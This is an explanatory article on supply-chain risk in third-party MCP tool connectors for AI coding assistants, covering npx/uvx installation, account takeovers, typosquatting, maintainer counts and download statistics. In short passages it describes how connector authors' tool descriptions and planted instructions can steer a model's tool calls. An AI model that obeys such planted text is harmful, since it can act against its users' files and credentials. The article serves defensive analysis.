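# Supply-chain security of third-party tool connectors for AI coding assistants and agents

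## What tool connectors are and how they are installed

A tool connector is a small program that connects an AI application to something outside it, such as a folder of files, a database, an email account or a web service. A language model only produces text, so when a coding assistant such as Cursor queries a database or opens a support ticket, another program has to do the work and return the result. That program is often a connector. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Without a shared standard, each application needs its own integration code for every outside tool, as Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*.

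Many connectors are ordinary software packages that anyone can download for free from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, its counterpart for Python. A package's supply chain is everything that shapes it before it runs: the code its author wrote, the code the author reused from other people, and the services that store and deliver both. Supply-chain security deals with attacks and failures anywhere in that chain. Connectors often run on a developer's own computer, hold working passwords, and act when a language model calls them.

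### Hosts, connectors and tools

The Model Context Protocol (2026) calls the AI application the host. Claude Code, Claude Desktop and the editor Visual Studio Code are all hosts. It calls the connector an "MCP server", which misleads newcomers because the server may be a program on the user's own laptop. A tool is a single function that a connector offers. One file system connector, for example, has separate tools for reading, creating, moving and searching files.

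The host first requests a list of tools from each connector. For each tool, the connector returns a name, a plain-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a specification of the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists and gives the combined list to the model. When the model outputs a tool call, the host forwards it to the right connector and adds the answer to the conversation. The model and the connector never communicate directly, but text from the connector's author still enters the model's input through the tool descriptions and the answers.

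A local connector runs on the same machine as the host. The host starts it as a process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output ("stdio"), the text channels that command-line programs use. A remote connector runs on someone else's machine, and the host contacts it over the web. Sentry, an error-tracking service, runs its own remote connector. The host identifies its user to a remote connector with an access token, preferably obtained through OAuth, a scheme for granting limited access without sharing a password.

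A remote connector's code never runs on the user's computer, so mcp.directory's *npm supply-chain attacks and MCP* (2026) recommends remote connectors wherever a reputable operator offers one. But the user must then trust the operator with the token and the data, and the operator can replace the code at any time without the user installing anything.

Some setups combine remote and local connectors. In *Claude Desktop*, a setup page for users of its FileMaker database, Claris tells them to reach its remote connector through mcp-remote, an npm package that runs locally. People who believe they are using a remote service are therefore also running an npm package, and the instructions specify its newest version.

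### One installation, step by step

Installing a local connector usually means pasting a few lines into the host's configuration file. For an invented note-taking service the entry might look like this:

```
"notes": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-notes-connector"],
  "env": { "NOTES_API_KEY": "..." }
}
```

The user finds the entry in the connector's instructions or on a listing site, fills in the key and restarts the host. The host then runs the command every time it starts. The Model Context Protocol project's official guide to local connectors uses this installation process with Claude Desktop.

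The command, npx, comes with npm and runs a package, downloading it first if necessary. Normally npx asks for confirmation before installing anything, which npm says is to guard against mistyped package names. The "-y" flag skips this confirmation, so the user loses the only prompt at which they might notice a misspelling. Removing "-y" would probably not restore the prompt, because npm assumes yes when the program's input isn't connected to a terminal, and here the host uses that input to exchange messages.

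Next, npm turns the bare name into a particular version. If the current project already contains the package, npx uses that copy. Otherwise npm checks the registry and usually picks the version that the publisher has tagged "latest". Few users know, however, that since mid-2024 npm has preferred versions marked as compatible with the installed release of Node.js, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. A very old version with no such marking counts as compatible with every release. Microsoft's *Your agent just scaffolded a project from 2020* (2026) describes a test in which npx skipped version 1.23.0 of a Microsoft development kit and installed version 1.11.0, from July 2020, without reporting an error. The same bare name can therefore install different versions on different machines or on different days.

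npm now downloads the package along with its dependencies, the other packages whose code it reuses. Those have dependencies of their own. A package that arrives only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency, and a connector with a few hundred lines of code can bring in hundreds of them. Some packages also contain install scripts, code that runs at this stage, before the connector has started. Older versions of npm ran all such scripts by default, while npm 12 blocks any that the user has not approved.

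Finally, npx starts the connector as a process under the user's own account, so it can do anything with files that the user could. The official file-system connector takes a list of permitted folders in its configuration entry, but the connector's own code enforces that list, so a malicious connector could ignore it. The process also receives the key from the configuration entry, and every dependency loaded into the process can read that key. The host requests the list of tools only after all this. Any prompt it shows the user before a tool call comes too late to stop anything that ran during installation or start-up.

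Installing a Python connector works in much the same way. The usual command is uvx, part of Astral's package manager uv. It also finds a package by name, fetches the dependencies and runs the result. It uses a disposable environment, separate from the user's other Python projects, to prevent version conflicts. The process can still reach the user's files because this environment is not a sandbox.

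### What happens at the next launch

Both commands cache the packages they download, but they reuse the cached copies differently. According to Astral's uv reference page, *Tools*, uvx installs the latest version on first use and then keeps using the cached copy until the user requests another version or clears or refreshes the cache. When the user gives npx a package name without a version, it always uses the latest one, as an npm maintainer confirmed in the discussion of a bug report by jeff-an (2024), *npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match*. According to a code change that npm (2026) merged in April, npx reuses the cached copy of a registry package if it matches the version npm has just looked up, and otherwise installs the package again.

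So a malicious release can reach an npx user the next time they open the host application, with no further action on their part. An existing uvx user would keep the older, clean copy, but someone who first ran uvx while the malicious version was current keeps that version even after the registry removes it. Fixes also reach npx users faster than uvx users. This behavior varies in practice. The bug report concerned npx commands that specified a range of versions and behaved differently on different machines. npm also checks that data leaving its main download cache is identical to what went in, which guards against corruption but not against a package that was malicious to begin with.

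Version pinning removes much of the uncertainty. The user names an exact version, such as "example-notes-connector@1.4.2", and npx runs that version until someone edits the entry. But a pin fixes only the version of the connector itself. If its author specified dependencies as ranges ("any 2.x release"), a fresh installation can pick up new versions of those dependencies. A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version and checksum of every package in the dependency tree. mcp.directory lists pins and lockfiles first in its checklist, but an npx line in a host's configuration has no project folder to hold a lockfile. A user who wants one has to install the connector in its own folder and point the host at that copy.

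### Who publishes connectors

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which tracked public connectors, lists four kinds of publisher: developers of AI agents such as Anthropic, digital service companies such as Asana, established businesses such as Griffin Bank, and open-source developers. The MCP project also publishes some, including the file-system connector. Individuals often publish a connector before companies do. An unofficial Google Calendar connector appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024, within weeks of the protocol's release, while Anthropic and OpenAI added their own Google Calendar tools in April and August 2025, respectively. During those months, users who wanted the function had a reason to trust a stranger's code. Stein also found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new connectors in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

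Anyone with an npm account can publish a public package under a plain name, according to npm's *Creating and publishing unscoped public packages*. Each user and organization also gets a scope, a prefix that matches the account name, as in "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem". Only the owner of a scope can add packages to it, and npm suggests that organizations use scopes to mark their official packages. This helps users who already know the right prefix, but a plain name doesn't show whether the company whose service it mentions had any part in the package.

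Every maintainer of an npm package has the same rights to publish new versions, change the package's public details and add other maintainers. npm has no lesser role that lets someone propose a release but not publish it, and no built-in requirement that a second maintainer approve a release. A package with five maintainers is therefore not necessarily safer than a package with one. More people may be reading the code, but an attacker needs to steal only one of the five accounts to publish a new version.

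### Whom the user trusts

A user who pastes that entry relies on the connector's publisher, the maintainers of its dependencies, the package registry, the directory or web page that supplied the command, and the host application.

The publisher can change the connector at any time, and so can anyone who obtains the publisher's credentials. In an attack of the second kind, called an account takeover, the malicious version appears under the package's real name and comes from the real account, so users see a package with a good record. Maintainers of the connector's dependencies can also change it indirectly, though the user has probably never heard of them. According to mcp.directory, in June 2026 an attacker used an employee's compromised GitHub account to get malicious code into at least 32 releases under the scope @redhat-cloud-services. Checking the scope would not have exposed the attack,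 because the scope was genuine.

A registry delivers the files published under the name it receives, even if the user meant a different package. Typosquatting attackers exploit this by registering a name that resembles a popular one and waiting for people to mistype or misremember the original. In *New Package Monikers*, ashleygwilliams explains that npm blocks a new unscoped package if its name matches an existing one once dots, dashes and underscores are removed. This rule doesn't catch imitations that add letters, such as "easy-day-js", which imitates the date library "dayjs". In June 2026, attackers compromised the packages of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents, and made them depend on "easy-day-js".

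Directories such as Smithery and MCP.so list connectors and often supply the installation command. If a listing is wrong, a user can copy the command correctly and still install the wrong package. mcp.directory, itself a directory, advises installing from curated listings, which is reasonable if someone actually reviews them. Anthropic offers a more controlled version for Claude Desktop. *Getting started with local MCP servers on Claude Desktop* describes extensions that install with one click from a list Anthropic has reviewed, so users rely on that review and don't have to edit a configuration file.

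The host application starts whatever program the configuration names, hands over the keys and determines which tool calls go through.

### How a connector differs from an ordinary library

Much of this applies to any npm package. Developers have run strangers' code for years, and a malicious library can read files and steal keys just as a malicious connector can. Majeed and colleagues therefore treat connectors as a new kind of software dependency. They studied 1,723 open-source applications that use connectors, and they describe differences from ordinary dependencies that directly affect risk.

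The main difference between a connector and a library is what controls when the code runs. A library's functions run where a programmer has written a call to them, and a reviewer can find those calls by reading the program. With a connector, the model chooses which tool to call and with what inputs during the conversation, based partly on descriptions written by the connector's author. A library's author has no comparable way to influence the program that uses it. The list of tools can also change after installation, because MCP allows a connector to add or alter tools while it is running and notify the host. Only 37.2% of the applications in the study require a person's approval before a tool runs.

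Connectors are also harder to keep track of. A JavaScript project declares its libraries in a file called package.json, where other software can find and check them. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues examined, 85.2% also keep their list of connectors in a file, but that file has no standard name across applications. A company that audits its package.json files could easily miss a connector that one employee added to a desktop application.

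Connectors may also need credentials. An email connector, for example, can't work until the user gives it access to a mailbox. If its publisher turns dishonest or loses control of its publishing account, the next version of the connector will already have that access. An attacker who slips code into a date-formatting library, which needs no password, would still have to find something worth stealing.

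## The June 2026 count of npm packages and their maintainers

In June 2026 Jacob Krell, writing for the security company Suzu Labs, counted 973 npm packages with "mcp" in their names. Of these, 71% had a single maintainer and 25% had no link to a source repository, the site (usually GitHub) where a project keeps its code and change history. Krell reports that 56% had been published in the previous 30 days and that the average age was 98 days, and compares the maturity of this supply chain to that of npm around 2015. The post also appeared on Security Boulevard as *973 MCP Packages, 71% Single-Maintainer* (2026).

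A package's maintainers on npm are the accounts with the right to publish it, and the people who write its code need not be among them (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019, *Small World with High Risks*).

Krell doesn't give the method or date of the search, but the figures can still be checked reasonably well against other counts and the way npm's search works. The 973 packages are almost certainly a sample from a much larger population, and the 30-day figure probably measures updates more than new packages. The 71% is believable, but it doesn't distinguish connectors from other npm packages.

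### How many connectors npm holds

In early July 2025, a year before Krell's post, npm already held at least 6,500 connectors, more than six times Krell's total. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, took a list of all npm package names, kept those that matched "mcp", and dropped every package that did not depend on a known MCP software kit, the ready-made code that developers use to build connectors. They don't state the npm total in figures, but the minimum of 6,500 follows from their other numbers. They collected 67,057 connectors from six sources, 52,539 of them from four directories. The other 14,518 came from npm and the directory Smithery, each of which held fewer than 8,000.

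Data from the catalogue site ecosyste.ms support the same conclusion. In January 2026, its page *npmjs.org "mcp" keyword* showed 9,344 npm packages tagged both "mcp" and "model-context-protocol". VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, found 17,845 likely connector projects on GitHub in June 2025, after filtering out repositories that merely mention MCP. Many GitHub projects never become npm packages, so that figure is weak evidence about npm.

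Searching package names for "mcp" misses some connectors and counts some packages that aren't connectors. It misses the official file-system connector, "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", and would also miss "server-dice-roll" and "search-papers", two connectors on the ecosyste.ms page. It would count "@specweave/mcp-client", which uses connectors but isn't one. Searching by the "mcp" tag is no more accurate, because it includes plugins for a text editor called Plate, one of which had its last release more than four years earlier, well before MCP existed.

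None of this can explain the gap between Krell and Li and Gao, because they also began with a match on "mcp" and then added a second condition. A stricter filter should have given them a smaller number than Krell's. (Their filter isn't perfect either, since programs that only use connectors may depend on the same software kits.)

npm's search limits are a more likely explanation. In August 2025 npm's search page answered the query "mcp" with "1000+ packages found", so the displayed total stops at a thousand. Programs can query the same search directly, but Public APIs, a directory of such interfaces, puts the maximum at 250 results per request. npm's documentation for its search library warns that a program "may receive more, or fewer results" than it requested. Other people have probably run into such limits before. In the forum thread *Node no longer appearing in the palette manager or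 Node-RED catalog*, a user of the programming tool Node-RED noticed that its catalogue had exactly 1,800 entries while npm's search reported 2,016 matches, and suspected a cap.

Krell may have fetched four pages of 250 results and discarded the few without "mcp" in the name, which would leave a total close to 973. This is a guess, but it fits the number far better than a search of the whole registry does.

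### What "published in the last 30 days" probably means

Krell reads the 56% as growth and writes that more than half of these packages "materialized in the last month alone". That would mean about 545 new packages in a month and only about 428 older ones. This can't be right for npm as a whole, because a year earlier Li and Gao had already found at least 6,500.

npm's search results suggest where the figure came from. The date beside each package is that of its latest version. In August 2025, for example, a connector for the browser-automation tool Playwright appeared as version 0.0.32, published 13 days earlier, although a package at that version number has normally had many earlier releases. If Krell used these dates, 56% is the share of packages with a recent update, and 98 days is the average time since the last release. The two figures are arithmetically compatible on either reading.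 If the newer packages averaged 15 days, the others would have to average about 204.

Search ranking would then have pushed the share up. According to Public APIs, npm ranks results by quality, popularity and maintenance, which should favor packages with recent releases. Of the 20 packages listed in npm's August 2025 results, 13 had a new version within the previous 30 days. Only about 15 of the roughly 100 packages on the ecosyste.ms page did, or a third counting those marked "about 1 month". Neither page is a random sample, and they come from different months. But 56% is close to the share in npm's ranked results and well above the share in the less selective ecosyste.ms list.

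The same skew could make the 71% too low, because popular packages tend to have more maintainers and a sample from the top of a search ranking would understate the share with only one. On the ecosyste.ms page, about 82% of the packages with a listed maintainer count had one maintainer. Nine of the 17 packages with more than one belonged to a single scope, "@iflow-mcp", and each listed two. A few prolific publishers can therefore shift the percentage noticeably.

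Krell has not published the query, the date or the list of names, so readers cannot tell which packages the sample left out or whether the 71% would hold for all connectors on npm. Publishing them would answer most of these questions.

### Whether 71% is unusual

npm packages typically have one maintainer. Open Source Security (2025), a blog and podcast, analyzed ecosyste.ms data on 11.8 million open-source projects from many registries. The number of maintainers was unknown for about 4 million projects. Of the rest, about 7 million, or 90%, had one maintainer. The blog gives no exact percentage for npm alone, but it reports more than 4 million npm packages with a single maintainer and a similar pattern in every registry it examined. Connectors look slightly less likely than the average project to have a single maintainer, though the sampling problems above could easily account for the difference.

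Older data suggest that most npm packages already had only one maintainer in 2018. Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers per package in data up to April of that year. Since every package has at least one, at most 35% could have had more, so at least 65% had exactly one.

The 71% figure is high compared with popular packages, which are arguably a fairer comparison for a program that holds passwords. About half of the 13,000 npm packages with more than a million downloads a month had one maintainer, according to Open Source Security. On PyPI, *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) found that 23.7% to 42.6% of packages had one maintainer, depending on which scheme was used to select packages for support.

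Figures for the most downloaded npm packages conflict. Open Source Security found that only one of the ten packages with over a billion monthly downloads had a single maintainer. *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), from the package-scoring company Commit, reports that seven of the ten most downloaded packages have a single maintainer. The sources are less than a year apart. Changes in the ranking or in the account lists may explain part of the difference, but ten packages are too few to support a general claim.

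*Every 10th MCP server is one person* gives a much lower figure for connectors. Chi, who writes for Archestra, a company that sells a platform for running connectors, estimates that roughly 10% of the connectors in its catalogue have one developer. Archestra's scores draw on contributors, meaning people who have changed the code, while npm lists accounts that can publish. The two counts can differ widely for the same package, since a project with twenty contributors may have only one person who publishes releases. Chi also describes lone developers as a pattern in the "bottom decile" of the catalogue's scores, so the 10% may partly reflect Chi's choice of cutoff. For these reasons, it doesn't refute the 71%.

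Krell found that 25% of connectors had no source repository, but they still seem to do better than npm packages overall. Sandworm (2023), a team that analyzed npm's data, found that 1,716,770 of 3,342,873 packages, or just over half, had none. However, npm doesn't require a repository link, and a link alone doesn't show that the published package was built from the code in that repository.

### How well authors maintain connectors

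A maintainer count doesn't show whether anyone still works on the package. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, looked for signs of activity. Between July and September 2025 they collected 16,950 connector listings from six directories and discarded more than half of them. Their filter excluded placeholder repositories, unmodified copies of other projects, templates, and projects with no change in the past 12 months. It also flagged projects with fewer than five source files. They kept 8,060 connectors. Adding 341 applications that use connectors brought the total to 8,401 projects.

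The filter was fairly accurate by the researchers' own standard. When they checked 500 entries by hand, they agreed with its classification of invalid connectors 93.5% of the time. That standard is debatable in places, since a good connector can consist of a single file and a small project is not necessarily a poor one. The result is best read as a warning that directory totals include many entries that nobody could usefully install.

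Of the connectors that Guo and colleagues kept, 40.9% had been updated in the previous 90 days and another 37.2% in the previous year. They classify the remaining 21.9% as inactive for more than a year. That figure is hard to accept, because their own rules should have removed such projects and MCP was less than a year old when they collected the data. A repository unchanged since the summer of 2024 can't contain a working connector for a protocol released that November. Either some of the dates are wrong or some of the repositories aren't connectors, so 21.9% is not a reliable estimate of how often people abandon connectors.

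According to Majeed and colleagues, a study by Hasan and colleagues covered the health, sustainability, security and maintainability of 1,899 connectors and used static analysis, in which software inspects code without running it. Static analysis can find faults that registry data doesn't contain, regardless of how many maintainers a package has.

Inactivity is a weak sign of neglect, because a small, finished program may need no changes for months. *Weekend at Bernies* (2026), which covers open-source software in general, calls a repository dead only if there is evidence that its maintainers don't respond. Of 5,874 critical repositories, 48.8% were active, 20.2% dormant and 12.1% dead, with the rest unknown. Nobody seems to have applied this test to connectors on a large scale, but doing so would be more informative than counting accounts or recent updates again.

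### What changes when there is only one maintainer

When a connector has a single maintainer, there may be nobody else who reads a release before users get it. Ordinary mistakes show how little checking some connectors receive. Clawdbytes' *What I learned introspecting 922 npm MCP servers* (2026) describes an attempt to start 922 connectors from npm and list their tools. Eleven of them named a main file that didn't exist in the package, which a colleague would have noticed by trying to start them. A backdoor is harder to spot than a missing file, so the same lack of checking would have missed one too.

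Having only one maintainer also means that if that person falls ill, changes jobs or loses interest, no other account can publish a fix under the same name. Someone else can publish a repaired copy under a new name, but existing users' configuration files will still point to the old package. A second maintainer helps, provided that person is still active and still has access to the account.

Finally, a sole maintainer can add harmful code or hand the package to a stranger without asking anyone. The 2018 attack on event-stream, a popular npm package, began with such a handover. Zimmermann and colleagues recount that the attacker persuaded the maintainer to grant publishing rights and then removed the maintainer's account. Between those two steps, event-stream had two maintainers and would have scored higher on most scorecards than it did with one.

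### Why more maintainers can mean more risk

Some scoring schemes rate a package as safer when it has more maintainers. *We scored the top 50 MCP npm packages on supply chain risk* deducts 20 points from a package with one maintainer and 10 from a package with two, and adds 5 for five or more. It justifies the 20-point deduction on the grounds that one stolen token (a stored credential for publishing) compromises the whole package. One stolen token can also compromise a package with five maintainers, because any npm maintainer can normally publish alone.

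A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that each account has a 1% chance of takeover in a given year, and that takeovers are independent of each other. The 1% is only an illustration, since no source here measures the real rate. A package with one maintainer then has a 1% chance of an account takeover during the year. With six, the chance that all six accounts stay safe is 0.99 multiplied by itself six times, or about 94.1%. The chance that an attacker gets at least one is the remainder:

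1 − (0.99)^6 ≈ 5.9%

If each of n accounts has a yearly chance p of being compromised, the yearly chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When np is small, this is close to np, so doubling the number of accounts nearly doubles the risk.

The official MCP software kit for JavaScript, "@modelcontextprotocol/sdk", had six maintainers in April 2026, according to *The MCP SDK Looks Safe* (Pico, 2026). Many connectors depend on this kit, so a malicious release could spread widely.

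An approval rule affects an attacker's chance of success much more than the number of accounts does. If two named people must both approve every release, an attacker has to take over both accounts, and the chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. A more practical rule might let any two of the six approve. The chance of an attacker taking over at least two of the six accounts is about 0.15%.

| Who can publish | Independent takeovers | One attack gets every account or none |
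|---|---|---|
| One maintainer, alone | 1% | 1% |
| Any of six maintainers, alone | 5.9% | 1% |
| Any two of six, together | 0.15% | 1% |
| Two named people, together | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column assumes no independence between accounts, so an attack captures every account or none, and all four arrangements carry the same 1% risk. Real projects lie somewhere between the two columns. For example, maintainers who work for the same employer may use the same login system, and one phishing campaign can reach all of them. An approval rule therefore helps most when the approvers don't share devices, login systems or an administrator.

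The calculation leaves out some advantages of larger groups. Six people may notice a malicious release sooner than one, and so shorten the time it stays available. They may also protect their accounts better. If each of the six had a yearly risk of 0.1%, their combined risk would be about 0.6%, lower than that of one maintainer at 1%. The figures for joint approval are, if anything, too high, because they count two takeovers in the same year even if the first ended months before the second began. None of the percentages includes the risk of a dishonest maintainer, whom a second approver can stop if that approver reads the release and isn't part of the plan.

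Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about Node.js, proposes that a second maintainer should have to review and approve each release of a high-impact package, such as one in the top 0.1% by downloads. This would delay releases, including urgent security fixes. Most connectors currently couldn't follow the rule because they have only one maintainer. Recruiting another makes sense as a step toward the rule. Without the rule, a second maintainer might read the code and could fill in for the first, but attackers would also have another account they could steal and use to publish a release.

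The connector's own maintainers are also only a small share of the people it depends on. Zimmermann and colleagues found that an average npm package relied, through its dependencies, on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. If each maintainer's account had a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of an attacker taking over at least one of the 39 would be about 32%. This estimate is rough because it uses old data and treats every account as equally exposed. Pico makes a similar point about the official software kit, which has six maintainers but depends on packages with fewer. Eleven packages in its supply chain have a single maintainer and fall into Pico's "critical" category.

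One account can also control many packages. The 4 million single-maintainer packages that Open Source Security counted on npm belonged to about 900,000 maintainers, an average of more than four per maintainer. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes how an attacker used one maintainer's account in September 2025 to publish malicious versions of 18 packages, including the widely used "debug" and "chalk". Counting each package separately would treat these as 18 independent risks.

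### What a maintainer count can measure

A package's maintainer count is the number of accounts that can release a new version. It shows how many accounts need protection and whether anyone else could publish a fix if the main author disappeared. A company that relies on a connector with one maintainer has good reason to ask about a successor or to keep its own copy of the code.

The count is a poor guide to how many people maintain the packages. Zimmermann and colleagues suspected that several Microsoft developers shared one npm account, "types", so a package with one listed maintainer can have a team behind it. Five of a package's six listed maintainers may also have left years ago without giving up their access. Their accounts add risk even though they no longer review the code.

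Readers also cannot tell from the maintainer count which publisher is genuine. Li and Gao found 408 groups of npm packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages had different maintainers. Many of the lookalikes are probably honest attempts to connect the same service, but an impostor's package would have one maintainer, as most genuine packages do.

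It would be more useful, for judging the risk of a malicious release, to know how many people must approve each release and how well they protect their accounts. Krell's figures cover neither, and a fuller count of the same kind wouldn't either.

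## What download figures show about adoption

Krell counts an unused package the same as one that runs on thousands of laptops. Download figures should help distinguish them. Stein's March 2026 study uses these figures to estimate which connectors people install and what those connectors let an AI agent do. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 connectors, and its clearest finding is that a handful of connectors receive most of the downloads. It is much harder to estimate how many people use them, because build servers and other automated systems produce so many of the downloads.

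### How Stein matched connectors to downloads

Stein began with 73,338 candidates from GitHub and the directory Smithery and kept 19,388. The study left out duplicates, projects with no stars (bookmarks that any GitHub user can give), entries that a language model judged not to be connectors, and connectors whose descriptions didn't clearly name their tools.

Stein could match 3,854 of these, about one in five, to packages on npm or PyPI, and collected their monthly downloads from November 2024 to February 2026. The packages had 78 million downloads in total over that period. Monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

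The other 15,534 connectors may still be in use. Some run on their operator's own machines, and users can run others directly from source code on GitHub without going through a registry. Many are probably experiments that only their authors ever ran. Download data can't distinguish these cases, so every percentage "of downloads" in the study covers only the matched fifth of connectors.

That fifth is skewed toward programmers. Stein checked this against Smithery's own usage counts, which include connectors hosted online. Software and IT tools made up about 80% of use there, compared with 90% of downloads from npm and PyPI.

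### What the downloaded connectors can do

Tools for software development and IT make up 67% of the tools Stein found, and connectors that mainly offer these tools receive 90% of downloads. Developers are therefore the people most exposed to a malicious connector, and their computers tend to hold source code, cloud passwords and publishing tokens.

Stein also used a language model to sort tools by whether they read information, reason about it or act on something, for example by editing a file or clicking a button on a web page. Human checkers agreed with the model 81% of the time. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among connectors from registered companies.

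Stein counts each download of a connector as one use of every tool on it, which is a strong assumption. A connector with 25 tools and 1,000 downloads thus contributes 25,000 uses, even though the model may never call most of those tools. The 65% is best read as a measure of what people have enabled their agents to do. Only 36% of published tools take actions, so the rise comes largely from a few popular connectors, especially those that control a browser or a whole computer.

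The shift matters most when a model makes a mistake or follows planted instructions, since a model with only read-only tools can do less damage. It matters less when the connector itself is malicious, because a local connector's code can delete files even if its only listed tool is a weather forecast.

The share of new connectors built with AI assistance rose from 6% to 62%, but this measures publishing, not adoption. Stein counted a project as AI-assisted if its first 30 days contained at least one trace of AI use, such as a commit that names an AI tool as co-author or a configuration file for a coding agent. This method probably misses many AI-assisted projects. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged 85 of the descriptions to be AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85 projects. On the other hand, a configuration file doesn't show how much of the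 code an AI wrote. AI assistance lets one person publish more connectors than they could carefully maintain, though it doesn't prove that the code is bad.

### A few connectors receive most downloads

On npm, the top 13 connectors accounted for 79.3% of downloads, and the top tenth for 93.1%. Downloads were less concentrated on PyPI, where the top 13 accounted for 42.9% and the top tenth for 74.5%.

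Stein doesn't list the 13, but names Microsoft's connector for the browser-automation tool Playwright as contributing to the growth in tools that act. The connector had 6.2 million downloads in a month in spring 2026, according to ecosyste.ms' *@playwright/mcp* page. That is nearly half of the 14 million that Stein recorded for all matched connectors in February, though the two figures cover different months.

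Companies publish many of the most downloaded connectors. Connectors that Stein classes as official, meaning published by a registered company, offer under 5% of the tools but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads. The 71% single-maintainer figure counts every package equally, but the average download probably goes to a package with more maintainers than the average package has.

Concentration partly helps defenders. If the publishers of a few dozen packages required two people to approve every release, the rule would cover most connector downloads on npm. But an attacker who took over one leading package could reach a large share of users at once.

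### What counts as a download

npm counts a download whenever its servers successfully deliver a package file. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a post from 2014, explains that the total includes automated build servers, mirrors (servers that keep copies of a registry) and robots that fetch every package for analysis. npm advised readers to use the figures as a rough sign of popularity and warned that they are not numbers of users. They aren't numbers of tool calls either. Once a connector is running, an agent can call it a thousand times without adding a download.

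Build servers probably inflate download counts the most. They test software automatically whenever someone changes it, often on a short-lived virtual machine that starts with an empty cache, so each new machine downloads the same package again. According to SD Times, the security company Sonatype found that the three largest cloud providers generated 86% of downloads in its data, and that much of the traffic was repeat downloads of this kind. Stein's finding that about half of PyPI's connector downloads come from the United States may partly reflect where cloud companies keep their machines.

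A single automated system can distort even a very large download count. Amplifying's *npm downloads*, which tracks coding agents, describes a week in spring 2026 when daily downloads of OpenAI's Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then immediately fell back. Amplifying attributes the jump to automated traffic around a release. Some inflation is also deliberate. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, 2025) notes that ready-made tools can raise a package's npm count.

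Launching a connector repeatedly does not add a download each time, because npx reuses its cached copy until a new release appears. Users who accept the latest version then download the connector again, so frequent releases raise the count without adding users. Playwright's connector reached version 0.0.79 in its first 17 months, roughly one release a week, so a daily npx user could have added dozens of downloads. A uvx user running a Python connector on the same release schedule would have added only one if they never asked for an update. Counts from npm and PyPI are therefore not directly comparable.

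According to PyPI Stats, a site run by the Python Software Foundation, mirrors probably lower the download counts of common packages and inflate those of rare ones. A company mirror may download a popular connector once and pass it on to hundreds of employees, while public mirrors copy obscure packages that nobody has requested. PyPI Stats excludes downloads by known mirrors by default, so its totals can be lower than other sites' for the same package.

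Some use doesn't appear in public registry figures. A user who adds a ready-made connector to Claude's website downloads no package. Chrome's connector is built into version 2.0 of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, according to Chrome for Developers' *Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0*. A change in how a product is distributed can also look like a loss of users. Weekly npm downloads of Claude Code fell from about 13 million to 8 million in April 2026, after Anthropic began recommending installers that bypass npm. Amplifying attributes the drop to people switching installation methods, not to a decline in use.

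The faults matter most for small connectors. *SpellBound* (2020), a study of packages with deceptively similar names, estimated from the background traffic of mirrors and bots that a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have reached a real user. Most connectors in Stein's npm data probably fall below that threshold. The bottom 90% shared 6.9% of npm downloads, or at most 5.4 million, since the total for both registries was 78 million. If 13 connectors are 1% of the group, as Stein states, the bottom 90% averaged at most about 4,600 downloads each. Even if all of them had been online for only six months, that would be under 180 a week.

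### Ten developers and one build server

Suppose ten developers at a company use the same npm connector. Each starts the host application five times a day, Monday to Friday, and always accepts the newest version. All ten have last week's version in their caches, and the publisher releases a new one early on Monday. The company's build server runs 40 jobs a day, seven days a week, and each job needs the connector.

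The developers launch the connector 250 times that week but download it only ten times, once each for the new release. If every job on the build server gets a fresh machine, the server adds 280 downloads. Small changes in the set-up alter the total completely:

| Set-up | Developers | Build server | Weekly downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh machine for every job | 10 | 280 | 290 |
| Build server keeps a cache | 10 | 1 | 11 |
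| Build server keeps a cache, no new release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Developers switch to a hosted connector, fresh machine for every job | 0 | 280 | 280 |

The same ten people use the connector in every row. In the last row, all the registry traffic comes from the build server, so the download chart would barely change if every developer stopped using the package.

### Current figures for leading packages

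The figures below cover two connectors and the official MCP software development kits. They come from different months in 2026, so they indicate rough scale but don't support a ranking.

| Package | Weekly downloads | When | Maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playwright connector (Microsoft) | 6.7 million | August | 5 |
| Chrome DevTools connector (Google) | 2.8 million | June | 3 |
| Official JavaScript kit | 23.9 million | late May | 6 (in April) |
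| Official Python kit | about 55 million | November | 4 |

The two connector rows come from *@playwright/mcp* and *chrome-devtools-mcp*, package reports by the scoring site DepScope. The JavaScript kit's download figure comes from *All Repositories*, a dashboard for the protocol's official projects, and the kit's maintainer count comes from Pico. For the Python kit, ecosyste.ms reported 235 million downloads in a month, shown in the table as a weekly average.

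The JavaScript figure shows that a single week's count can be unreliable. The same dashboard gave 143 million downloads for the previous 30 days, or about 33 million a week, and Pico had reported 31 million in April. The dashboard's latest daily count was 5.4 million, equivalent to almost 38 million a week. The weekly total may have been missing some days.

Sites also define "weekly" differently. Snyk's *chrome-devtools-mcp* page showed 545,400 weekly downloads in spring 2026, about a fifth of DepScope's June figure. Snyk explains on its page for the JavaScript kit that its number is a 12-month moving average that excludes weekends. For a package that is growing quickly, such an average is far below current downloads.

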